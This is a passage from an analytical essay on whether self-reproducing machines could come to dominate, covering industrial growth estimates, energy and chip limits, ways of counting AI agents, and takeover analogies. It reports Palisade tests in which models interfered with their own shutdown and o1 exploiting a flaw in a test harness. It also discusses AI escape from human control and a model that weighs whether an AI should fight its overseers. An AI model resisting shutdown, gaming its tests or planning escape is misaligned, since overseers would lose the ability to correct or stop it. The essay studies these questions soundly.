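Machines also wear out, so some of the yield has to go to replacing them. In American industry, equipment loses roughly 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 per cent. The table uses two illustrative rates of wear for the whole stock. In its last row, the owners reinvest only half the yield.

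| Yield reinvested each year | Wear each year | Net growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
| 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 4.3 years |

Halving reinvestment makes the capital stock take more than twice as long to double, because the same amount of capital wears out either way. If the owners reinvested only 8 cents on the dollar in this example, the stock would not grow.

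Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year estimate of the doubling time. It may be too short, because the calculation ignores human labor, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital (though robots would probably cost less), and because complex factories often take more than a year to build. But automated factories could run day and night, and much better management by AI systems might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

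They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, and twice as productively as the average person, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price depends on robot makers using existing factories, and a robot population that doubled every five months would need new ones within weeks. Allowing for new factories raises the estimate to one to two years, and cheaper AI engineering brings it back down to about a year.

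Neither method is precise. Davidson and Hadshar call the work a rough research note, and one of their appendices ends by suggesting "a few years" instead of one year. The first method also leaves out the mines and power companies that supply manufacturers with ore, gas and electricity. These suppliers need more capital than manufacturers do for each dollar they produce, and a self-reproducing network would have to double them as well.

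### Binder's estimate from industrial accounts

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, covers the whole chain of suppliers. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables to divide the economy into 398 sectors, and adds figures for how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. He then assumes that robots and computers do all the work now done by people, and calculates the fastest the economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

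Von Neumann, in work separate from his automaton, showed how to calculate such a rate. Let x be the list of what each sector produces in a year. On the fastest path, every sector grows at the same rate λ and nothing goes to waste:

x = Ax + Dx + λKx

Here A gives the goods each sector uses up, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and K the stock of equipment each sector needs per dollar of yearly output. With a single sector, λ = (1 − a − d) / k. Suppose a dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, requires 10 cents of repairs and replacements, and needs a dollar's worth of equipment. Then λ is 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles in about 1.4 years.

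With 398 sectors, the answer also depends on the mix of industries, and the fastest-growing mix is very different from today's. Machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Such an economy would mostly make goods used to produce other goods, and few consumer goods.

Replacing the workers costs little in this model. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot body that replaces labor worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. He also uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that one server with eight current AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers. Carlsmith's range spans a factor of ten thousand, so the number of workers a server could replace is much less certain than the price of the robot.

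The table shows Binder's results when all plants run around the clock except for normal maintenance. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel that need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
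| A share of output for people to consume | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder's central rate before resource costs and delays is therefore 0.79 a year. In the pessimistic case, where both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy takes just over two years to double. That figure assumes plants keep today's running hours, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.9 years in the table. If plants run around the clock, the pessimistic rate is 0.46 a year and the economy doubles in 1.5 years.

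In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) restates the result as a doubling "roughly every year" and writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect the growth rate significantly. In his earlier figures, such a rise cuts the growth rate by about two-fifths. That seems significant, though growth would still be far faster than anything on record.

Growth could be faster still if producers changed their methods. Today's methods save labor because labor is expensive, and they include offices, canteens and drivers' cabs that robots would not need. Binder estimates that the doubling time would fall to four to eight months if producers dropped these, managed every plant nearly as well as the best, built cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and revived some older methods that used more labor and less machinery. He is most confident about dropping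 the offices. The other changes depend on how far engineers could push trade-offs that nobody has tried at this scale.

### A maximum under strong assumptions

All these figures are upper limits for an economy using particular methods. They apply only after capable robots exist, and Binder does not calculate when that will be. He also assumes that the economy already has the right mix of industries, that it trades with nobody, and, in the fastest cases, that people consume nothing.

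The first doubling would take longer because today's economy has the wrong mix. Binder estimates that if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Machine tools would run short, and the prices of physical goods would rise for a while as investors outbid each other for them. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

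Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems a fair criticism of Binder's calculation, which cannot support its own starting assumption. Binder defends that assumption separately, arguing that any AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could also operate a robot, because those jobs already include spatial reasoning and real-time control. He adds that the hardware is good enough, pointing out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and that amputees farm and weld with hooks that have no sense of touch.

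The manipulators show that a machine under skilled control can do delicate work, but not that it can do so cheaply, for years, in millions of different places, which was much of what Lee doubted in his debate with Cotra. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes a description of humanoids in Chinese factories as "only half as efficient as humans". In Binder's model, this inefficiency alone would matter little, because two such robots can replace one worker at twice the price of one robot. Tasks that no robot can do are a more serious problem.

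Binder answers that people whom robots replace elsewhere could do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Lee's objection that the leftover work is scattered across many places applies here too. If Binder is right, machines could multiply greatly while still depending on people, so rapid growth would not show that they had become independent.

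### Energy

Building a power system takes energy, and the system cannot grow faster than it replaces that energy. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce enough for a second panel. Even if nothing else limited them, panels could not multiply faster than this allows.

Every sector has a payback time of this kind, the time its equipment needs to produce enough to replace itself and all its suppliers' contributions. In Binder's model, the energy sectors have the longest. With today's technology, the payback time is about 40 days for oil and gas extraction, 30 for electricity generation, 29 for machine tools, and 18 for iron and steel. If solar panels supplied all the electricity and electricity replaced other fuels, the payback time for generation would rise to about 19 months, while that for machine tools would stay at 29 days.

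This is because a coal or gas plant costs relatively little to build and then burns fuel throughout its life, whereas most of the cost of a solar farm comes before it produces any power. That delay is a serious drawback for an economy trying to double quickly. But in a version of the model where today's energy mix allows growth of 1.15 a year, making all energy free would raise the rate only to about 1.5, because machinery and steel would then limit growth.

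*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares the main sources of supply, again with plants working around the clock and before any construction delays:

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
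| Solar with four hours of batteries, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Fossil fuels are the fastest energy source but could not last. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. That might not matter to machines, but it would matter to people and to any machines that still depended on people or crops.

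The solar figure is optimistic in one respect, since it includes only four hours of batteries, which will not last through a night. Nuclear plants run at night but take years to build, and the figures in the table leave out that delay. Binder thinks that at today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Once installed, solar panels also need no fuel deliveries that someone else could cut off, an advantage that a growth rate does not measure.

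Engineers might eventually do much better. Manufacturers build today's panels to last for decades, but in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel would only need to last about a year. Binder calculated that a minimal solar power system, with very thin panels, batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. The system and the factories that build it could together double in roughly two weeks. This design relies on perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers have not yet produced at scale. The result also covers only energy, and the supply chains for robots and chips are longer and harder to analyse.

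### Chip factories

Chips may be the hardest part of the network to speed up. An engineer who builds AI models for a chip factory estimates that even if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, and capable humanoid robots also appeared, chip production would grow only 20 to 30 per cent faster over the next two or three years than it does now. Production of advanced chips would grow by 17 to 18 per cent a year instead of 14, and would still take more than four years to double.

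The reasons are mostly physical. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and a customer may wait 12 to 18 months for one. Turning a silicon wafer into working chips can take months and thousands of steps. No simulation fully captures how these steps affect each other, so engineers learn to make a new chip reliably by producing wafers, finding the faults, changing the settings and trying again. This has taken one or two years in the past. AI could analyse each round much faster but would still have to wait for the wafers. On this view, humanoid robots would help little because specialised machines already do nearly all the production work.

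The engineer admits that the estimate is a guess from experience, and it covers only a few years. Binder's rates are for a later economy, in which the suppliers' suppliers have also had time to expand. He replies to such worries that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy would need, and that builders can make up for long waits by starting more factories sooner. Controlling a robot may also not require the most advanced chips, and older kinds are much easier to make.

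The number of chips already in use helps his case. If one server with eight chips can replace more than a hundred workers, ten million chips could replace more than 125 million. On that assumption, chip production could lag for years before it limited the supply of robot workers. But if matching a person takes a hundred times as much computing, the same chips would replace little more than a million people, and a chip shortage would begin almost at once.

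The argument from cost is weaker. A part can be a tiny share of spending and still stop production when it is missing, as the lunar factory's four tonnes would. An estimate based on input-output tables, which record dollars, assumes that money can buy a second ASML at the same price as the first. The disagreement is over whether a lot of money can make a very complicated supply chain grow several times faster than it ever has, which nobody has tried.

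### Workers, building time and customers

Skilled people are also scarce. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) reports that the American chip industry was short of about 13,000 workers in 2022, including 7,000 engineers and 4,000 technicians and tradespeople. Estimates of how many extra workers it will need by the early 2030s range from 70,000 to 120,000. Engineers new to chips typically need one or two more years of training. Projects in Arizona and Ohio have reportedly run late and over budget because they lacked electricians and pipefitters with experience in cleanrooms, the nearly dust-free halls where chips are made.

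This objection affects the start of an industrial explosion more than its later speed. Once robots can fit pipes, manufacturers can build more robots instead of finding more pipefitters, and removing the shortage of workers is the central idea of Binder's model. Until then, people would have to build the first automated factories, and Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. The industry representatives whom Karsten and Koslosky consulted worried less about a shortage of technicians than about a shortage of people with advanced degrees, and AI may be able to replace some of those people sooner than it can replace technicians.

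Construction takes time even when labor is cheap. Most factories take one or two years to build, and advanced chip factories take two to four. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials that sit in an unfinished building for two years miss more than two doublings. In Binder's model, a two-year delay for every structure would cut the central growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49, or one doubling every 1.4 years. He thinks robot crews could build much faster, and points out that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Materials also arrive gradually during construction, so on average they wait only about half the building time. But a car factory is much simpler than a chip factory, and thousands of projects at once may not go as fast as one well-supported project.

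Demand might run out too, since people may not want twice as many things every year. Binder answers that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is between three and four doublings, so a lack of demand might slow growth within about five years of growth reaching full speed. Rivalry between states could keep growth going for longer, since at these rates a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's output. Human demand would also not limit machines that controlled their own factories, because they would not need customers.

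Governments could also forbid the growth. Like Moravec, Binder thinks competition between countries would make a ban very hard to keep, and he expects that "someone would say yes". That may be right in the long run, but in the first few years a country that said yes would still have to get its chip-making equipment from the few places that make it.

### Robots and automated plants today

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counts 5 million industrial robots, mostly programmable arms, in use worldwide in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. At that rate the number doubles about every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, but the total grew by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones that had gone out of service. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 robots for professional services such as transport and cleaning,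 an increase of 24 per cent.

Factories still have far fewer robots than workers. IFR reports a world average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, and 1,066 in South Korea, which has the most. According to MERICS, most of the robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines that do one job.

Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing very fast. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025 (cited in Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) put shipments in the first half of 2026 at over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its total for the first nine months of the year was more than 38,000, according to a Russian news report of 4 December, Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

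ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists conflicting counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year, from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Their uses matter more for self-reproduction than their number. Of the 22,000 humanoids in Counterpoint Research's count, more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, performance, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent. Only about 4,000 therefore went to work that a self-reproducing network would need, and few of those can have been making other robots.

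Some industrial sites already run with very few people present. Rio Tinto operates driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Many hydroelectric stations, wind farms and solar farms have nobody on site for long periods, although a nuclear plant still employs hundreds of people. In advanced chip factories, automatic carriers move wafers between the machines that process them.

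People in these places mostly look after the equipment. Mechanics service the driverless trucks, and crews drive out to repair turbines and power lines. Technicians who install, adjust, maintain and repair the machines hold nearly half the jobs in American chip foundries, according to Karsten and Koslosky. Scientists and engineers, who improve the process and trace its faults, make up 39 per cent of the country's chip-making workforce. Repair is hard to automate because every breakdown is a little different.

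## Whether numbers or occupied space would make machines dominant

Dominance by abundance seems the easiest kind for machines to reach, because factories that copied themselves every year or two would soon produce an enormous number of machines, all of which would need space. However, it is hard to say how many machines there are when they are software.

### Counting machines

Suppose a city of 300,000 people relies on one AI model for deliveries, cleaning and repairs. The operator runs 10,000 instances of the model on 2,000 chips, five to a chip. Each instance steers 40 robots and reads and writes as much in a day as 20 office workers.

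| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Sets of weights | 1 |
| Chips | 2,000 |
| Instances | 10,000 |
| Office workers who could do the same reading and writing | 200,000 |
| Robots | 400,000 |

The machines outnumber the people only if one counts robots. The operator could easily change some of the other counts. If it split each instance's work between two, the city would have 20,000 instances doing what 10,000 did before. It could also put a single instance in charge of all the robots. Amazon has partly done this with DeepFleet, a single model that the company says coordinates how its whole robot fleet moves. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon just deployed its one-millionth robot in its warehouses* reports that the company would soon have more robots than people in its warehouses.

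A count of chips may not show how many thinking machines there are, even though each chip is a solid object in a definite place. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a company may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while a single chip handles several conversations at once. They think it makes more sense to count the model once for each conversation, wherever the hardware is, because a conversation has a good deal of internal continuity. To choose each new word, a model looks up results that it stored while processing the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than today's leading models, choosing the next word after the first hundred draws on 64,000 links to these stored results (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 earlier words). The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued that little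 more than the transcript connects one step to the next, in which case there would be no lasting individual to count.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea of counting *personas*, the characters that models adopt, such as a helpful assistant. If a persona counts once per conversation, a chat in which the model changes character contains two individuals. If it counts once per model, ten thousand chats with the same assistant contain only one.

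When Caviola and Saad surveyed experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), they struggled to find a suitable rule for telling one digital mind from another, but judged that most answers would not depend much on having one. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts the roles that AI systems play for people, so a cluster of chips that provides a hundred people with virtual friends counts as a hundred systems. The estimate covers systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. It suggests hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, with robots a small part of the total, but the plausible range covers several powers of ten.

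Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, measure work instead, by comparing the amount of text a company's models process in a day with the amount a person processes by reading, thinking and writing. In October 2025 they concluded that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

For questions of control, it may be most useful to count agents by their goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a family's internet connection. The copies work with agents from several other companies, and one of them illegally connects the house to a defense contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should treat copies as one agent if they share goals and as several if they do not. They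 compare this with punishing identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty commits a crime and does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either escapes punishment, punishing only one will not deter them either.

On this view, the city's machines are one agent if every instance follows the same plan, and two if half of them work for a rival company. There is little evidence about whether copies of a model care what happens to each other. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with their own shutdown, and did so more often when told in the prompt that they were the only copy. These models may have treated other copies as partial substitutes for themselves, or the more dramatic prompt may have affected them for some other reason.

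Comparing total weight avoids most of these difficulties. If each robot weighs 50 kilograms, the 400,000 robots weigh 20,000 tonnes, however many minds steer them. The city's people weigh about 18,000 tonnes. The robots would then be dominant by abundance over the people, though the example gives no reason to think that they run the city.

### Bacteria, ants and chickens

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for treating numbers as a measure of dominance. In *Full House* (1996) he argued that the Earth has always been in the "Age of Bacteria". A passage reprinted in the blog post *We live in the age of bacteria* (2018) calls bacteria the dominant forms of life "on any possible, reasonable, or fair criterion". They appear in the earliest fossils, from more than three and a half billion years ago. *Exuberant bacteria*, a review of *Full House* in Tes, adds that nothing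 matches them in numbers, variety of species or range of environments.

Gould was right that people overlook bacteria, but he went too far in calling them dominant by any reasonable criterion. Plants outweigh them about six to one. Bacteria also make no decisions, so they control nothing, although people cannot control most of them either. Machines might similarly spread until nobody could remove them, without gaining any power over people.

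Ants are a middle case. There are roughly 20 quadrillion of them, about two and a half million per person, but together they weigh only about a fifth as much as humanity. Unlike bacteria, an ant colony acts together to defend a territory and drive rivals away from food, which is something like control over a few square metres. People can destroy any nest they find, but the United States spent years spraying insecticide across the South without eradicating the red fire ant. A machine population scattered over millions of sites might be just as hard to eradicate.

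Farm chickens show that large numbers alone don't make a species dominant. There are more than 20 billion of them, around three for every person, but they control nothing. People control even the size of the population, since farmers hatch chickens to meet the demand for meat and eggs. If people stopped eating chicken and eggs, the population would collapse within months.

In this respect today's AI instances are much more like chickens than like bacteria, because companies start and stop them to suit their customers. This might remain true of a far larger population. In Shiller's median case, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal secretaries and computer game characters, and demand limits their number rather than a shortage of chips. If there were ten billion such characters and people could switch them off, machines would outnumber people but would not be dominant by control.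 It would be more worrying if people tried to reduce the number and failed.

### Small groups that ruled large ones

Large numbers do not guarantee control, and they may not be necessary for it. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that they are not, citing three early sixteenth-century conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he had brought down the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

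Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology and greater skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks the conquerors gained from experience. He concludes that a small AI system might take over the world without technology far ahead of everyone else's.

Historians dispute the popular story that a few Spaniards toppled an empire. Restall (2023), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, stresses that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary role. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall estimates that 200 native soldiers fought alongside each Spaniard against the Aztecs, and that the combined force was four to five times the size of the enemy's. If so, the larger army won, and Spaniards made up only about half a per cent of it.

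In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains why so many native people helped Cortés. The city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and it gave Cortés tens of thousands of warriors, food and a safe place to retreat. Rulers in the region usually taxed conquered cities but let them keep their own politics and religion. Spain was instead beginning to impose direct rule, which its allies had not expected. Native forces also marched with the Spaniards into Guatemala and beyond. Gallup-Diaz (2010), in *Review of Indian Conquistadors*, reports that some of these peoples later portrayed themselves as victors rather than victims.

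These corrections do not refute Kokotajlo, who gives similar figures for Cortés's allies and counts winning them over as part of Cortés's skill. But they change the lesson, because Cortés still needed a very large army, even though he did not have to bring it with him. A few AI systems that wanted to rule would likewise need many people or robots to act for them. Kokotajlo imagines a war between human factions in which one side follows the advice of AI systems and wins, but by then the AI systems are the real rulers.

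Readers of the essay objected that smallpox had done more than technology or strategy. One pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies were no better armed than the Aztecs. That reader attributed the delay to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the period. Plague played no part in Afonso's success, but he had good ships and wanted ports, which are much easier to hold than an empire.

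All three cases are also successes. Kokotajlo doubts that the conquistadors had many failures, but Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have survived.

Small groups have also ruled large populations for generations. Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service had about a thousand senior officials, most of them British, in a country of nearly 300 million people. They could govern only because a much larger number of Indian clerks, police officers and soldiers carried out their orders.

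### When numbers matter

Having more machines helps most when they can share the work. According to *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level systems companies could run, thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. If that many AI systems of similar ability joined them, progress should speed up considerably. Physical work also has to happen in many places at once, so even a brilliant machine would need thousands of bodies to repair every power line after a storm.

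Numbers also matter in a fight. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much they matter when everyone on each side can shoot at everyone on the other. Let A and B be the sizes of the two forces, and a and b the rates at which each fighter puts enemies out of action. Then:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle, so fighting strength rises with the square of a side's numbers. A force outnumbered three to one needs fighters nine times as effective just to draw. In a sword fight in a narrow street, where people mostly fight one opponent at a time, its fighters need to be only about three times as effective. Even by that rule, a thousand Spaniards alone against 80,000 Aztec warriors, the lowest estimate Kokotajlo gives, would have had to be 80 times as effective. Machines with drone factories could build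 up numbers without finding allies.

How fast a population grows can matter more than how large it is. Suppose a hostile model is running at 10,000 sites and people shut down 99 per cent of them. Seven doublings would turn the remaining 100 sites into 12,800. If the model could copy itself onto idle chips and double every hour, it would recover in seven hours. If it had to build new chips first, recovery would take years, which would give people time to look for the remaining sites.

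### Separate niches and competitive exclusion

Very numerous machines would take up space, but whether that brought them into conflict with people would depend on where they wanted to be. Ecologists call the conditions and resources that a species needs its *niche*. Under the principle of *competitive exclusion*, two species that depend on the same scarce resource in the same place cannot coexist indefinitely, because the one that uses it better eventually replaces the other.

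The biologist Georgy Gause showed this in the 1930s with *Paramecium*, a genus of single-celled pond animals. Two species each did well alone in a tube of bacteria, but when he put them together, one died out. He then paired the species that had died out with a third that could feed on yeast at the bottom of the tube, and both survived. Ecologists call this *niche separation*. More generally, two competitors can coexist if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's.

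The weaker competitor may also survive in a place the stronger one cannot use. On Scottish shores, a small barnacle can live on rocks over most of the range between high and low tide, but a larger barnacle crowds it out lower down. The small barnacle survives near the top, where the larger one dries out.

One species excludes another only when both need the same thing, there is too little of it for both, and the weaker one has nowhere else to go. Even then, a predator or a disturbance may limit the stronger species. Exclusion also does not work in the usual way if the stronger species needs the weaker one, as machines now need people.

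Machines do not need air to breathe, water to drink or land to farm. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) suggests that they would look for places where they could capture energy, shed heat and manufacture precisely and reliably, and that these "need not coincide" with the places people like best. A desert could suit them well, although dust and the difficulty of cooling would be drawbacks.

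For now, companies put many data centers near cities because the power lines, network cables and technicians are there. Moravec may also be right that machines would compete with people for work even if they eventually prefer different places, since a robot in the Sahara could replace an accountant in Paris.

### The sunlight arithmetic

With steady growth, places that start out separate could eventually overlap. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts and human energy use at roughly 20 terawatts. Energy use would have to grow 8,700-fold to match the sunlight, which is about thirteen doublings (2¹³ is 8,192). At 2 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes 35 years, so thirteen take about 450. If an automated economy could double every year, it would need only thirteen years.

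People and machines would start competing for land much sooner. Land receives an average of about 180 watts of sunlight per square metre, counting nights and clouds. Solar panels that turned a fifth of this into electricity, with no gaps between them, would produce 36 watts per square metre. The last column of the table shows the heat that the same energy use would add to each square metre of the Earth's surface if it came from nuclear power instead.

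| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Area of panels | Added heat with nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.6 million km² | 0.04 watts per m² |
| 5 | 640 | 18 million km², slightly more than all cropland | 1.3 watts per m² |
| 6 | 1,280 | 36 million km² | 2.5 watts per m² |
| 8 | 5,120 | 142 million km², nearly all land | 10 watts per m² |
| 13 | 164,000 | About nine times the Earth's whole surface | 321 watts per m² |

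The Sahara is sunnier than average, but covering all of it with such panels would allow only four or five doublings. After that, machines would need other land, the sea or another source of energy.

Nuclear plants take up little land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels add less, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. After six doublings powered by nuclear energy, the added heat would be close to people's total warming effect on the climate today, about 3 watts per square metre. After thirteen, the Earth would have to shed more than twice as much heat as it does now. People and crops could not survive that, and machines would struggle to cool their chips.

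Any power that solar power satellites beamed down would end up as heat on Earth, so Ellery's claim that the satellites would avoid heating the climate would be true only if machines used the power in orbit.

Thirteen doublings are an extrapolation, and growth might stop well before then because machines become more efficient or their owners run out of uses for them. But if growth did continue, machines would soon have to spread beyond the deserts, even if they preferred to stay there.

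### Potapov's argument for leaving Earth

The same arithmetic gives machines a reason to leave Earth. A machine that wanted to escape human control could build an industrial base elsewhere and gradually stop depending on people. Potapov argues that writers on AI risk often assume that a machine seeking power would have to take over the Earth.

Potapov expects this to happen in stages. Machines in space would at first import precision parts and special tools from Earth, as NASA's lunar factory would, and later make more of these themselves. Potapov uses Mars as an example because it has many useful metals, as well as carbon dioxide and water ice, which provide carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. Ellery considers the Moon an ideal base for manufacturing, even though carbon and hydrogen are scarce there.

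Fighting people during the early stages would cut off the supplies that the machines still needed. Potapov explains this with a model by Saklakov, in which an AI system can either submit to human control, with some risk of shutdown each year, or pay a one-off cost to fight its way free. In a simple version:

Value of cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Value of fighting = r / (1 − γ) − C

Here r is the value of a year's operation, γ is how much next year counts compared with this one, p is the yearly chance of shutdown, and C is the value lost in the conflict. With invented figures of r = 1, γ = 0.95 and p = 0.05, cooperating is worth 10.3 and fighting is worth 20 − C, so fighting is the better choice if C is less than the value of 9.7 years of operation.

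Now suppose that the system can leave Earth and be out of danger after ten years, with the same yearly risk until then. Cooperating is now worth 13.7, and fighting is better only if the system's losses from it are below 6.3. But if becoming independent takes fifty years, the threshold stays at about 9.7, because the system will probably not last that long and gives little weight to what happens that far ahead. Potapov thinks even greatly improved robots might need several decades or a century. On such timescales, the argument depends mostly on an early conflict causing the machines very heavy losses, which it probably would while they still needed parts from Earth.

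AI companies today also replace their models within months. A model that cared about its own survival would gain little from a factory on Mars that opened decades after its retirement. The plan makes more sense for a machine that expected to keep running, or for a line of models that passed on the same goals.

Potapov argues that an independent machine would no longer need to fear shutdown or compete for the Earth's resources, so the main reasons for conflict would weaken. Potapov does not claim that machines would be benevolent, or that leaving Earth would solve the problem of aligning them. People might reasonably see an independent machine as a new danger, since they could no longer switch it off. They might also be unable to promise convincingly that they would keep cooperating, and machines might be unable to prove that they would not attack later. Machines on distant projects would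 need more autonomy and looser supervision, so getting their goals right beforehand would matter more.

### The cost of sparing the Earth

The Earth intercepts only about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's output. Machines already using all of that sunlight, about 174,000 terawatts, could double their power use another 31 times before they used the Sun's entire output. Some people conclude that superintelligent machines would have no reason to bother with the Earth.

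Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to this in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines machines surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. If they left a gap for the Earth, they would lose only that tiny fraction of their energy, but they would still lose some. Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, could have given a stranger the same fraction of his wealth, about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault could afford this but would not necessarily do it.

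Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could count on buying the sunlight. A much less productive trading partner can still have something worth selling, but what people produced with the sunlight might be worth less to the machines than what the machines could produce with it.

The argument assumes that at least some machines would keep expanding until they had used nearly all the available energy. Yudkowsky thinks companies would build such machines because persistent systems are more profitable than easygoing ones. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into another program and retrieve a piece of text. The program had failed to start, but the model found a flaw in the test system, started the program and had it print the text.

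This is good evidence that training can produce a persistent problem-solver, but o1 was working on a small task with a definite end, so its persistence does not show that it would try to acquire unlimited energy. Yudkowsky replies that an easygoing machine might still build a successor that was not easygoing, and that if one company stopped at easygoing machines, another would carry on. The second reply seems stronger because it does not require every machine to be ambitious.

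MIRI's essay does not show that machines would refuse to spare the Earth. A machine with even a slight wish to keep people alive could easily do so. Yudkowsky estimates that human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total, a very small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He argues that the Sun is so large that machines would give up little by sparing people, but that this gives them no reason to do it.

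Machines would also have a reason to use the Earth first, because the mines, factories and power lines they would start from are already here. Building anything around the Sun would require an enormous industry, and if machines expanded that industry on Earth, they could be competing with farmers for land after it had doubled only five times.

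## Whether control of resources would make machines dominant

If machines and farmers both wanted the same land, who got it would depend on who controlled it. "Control" can mean at least four things, which usually go together but can be split among different parties. At a reservoir, a town *uses* the water, a company *owns* it, an engineer *decides* how much to release each day, and anyone who can shut the valves and stop others from reopening them can *deny* it to everyone else. If an armed gang seizes the valves, the company keeps its title and the engineer keeps a schedule, but neither has much effect on where the water goes until someone removes the gang. Dominance by control, as defined earlier, consists of deciding and denying, so a group can have it without owning anything or using much itself.

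### What today's AI controls

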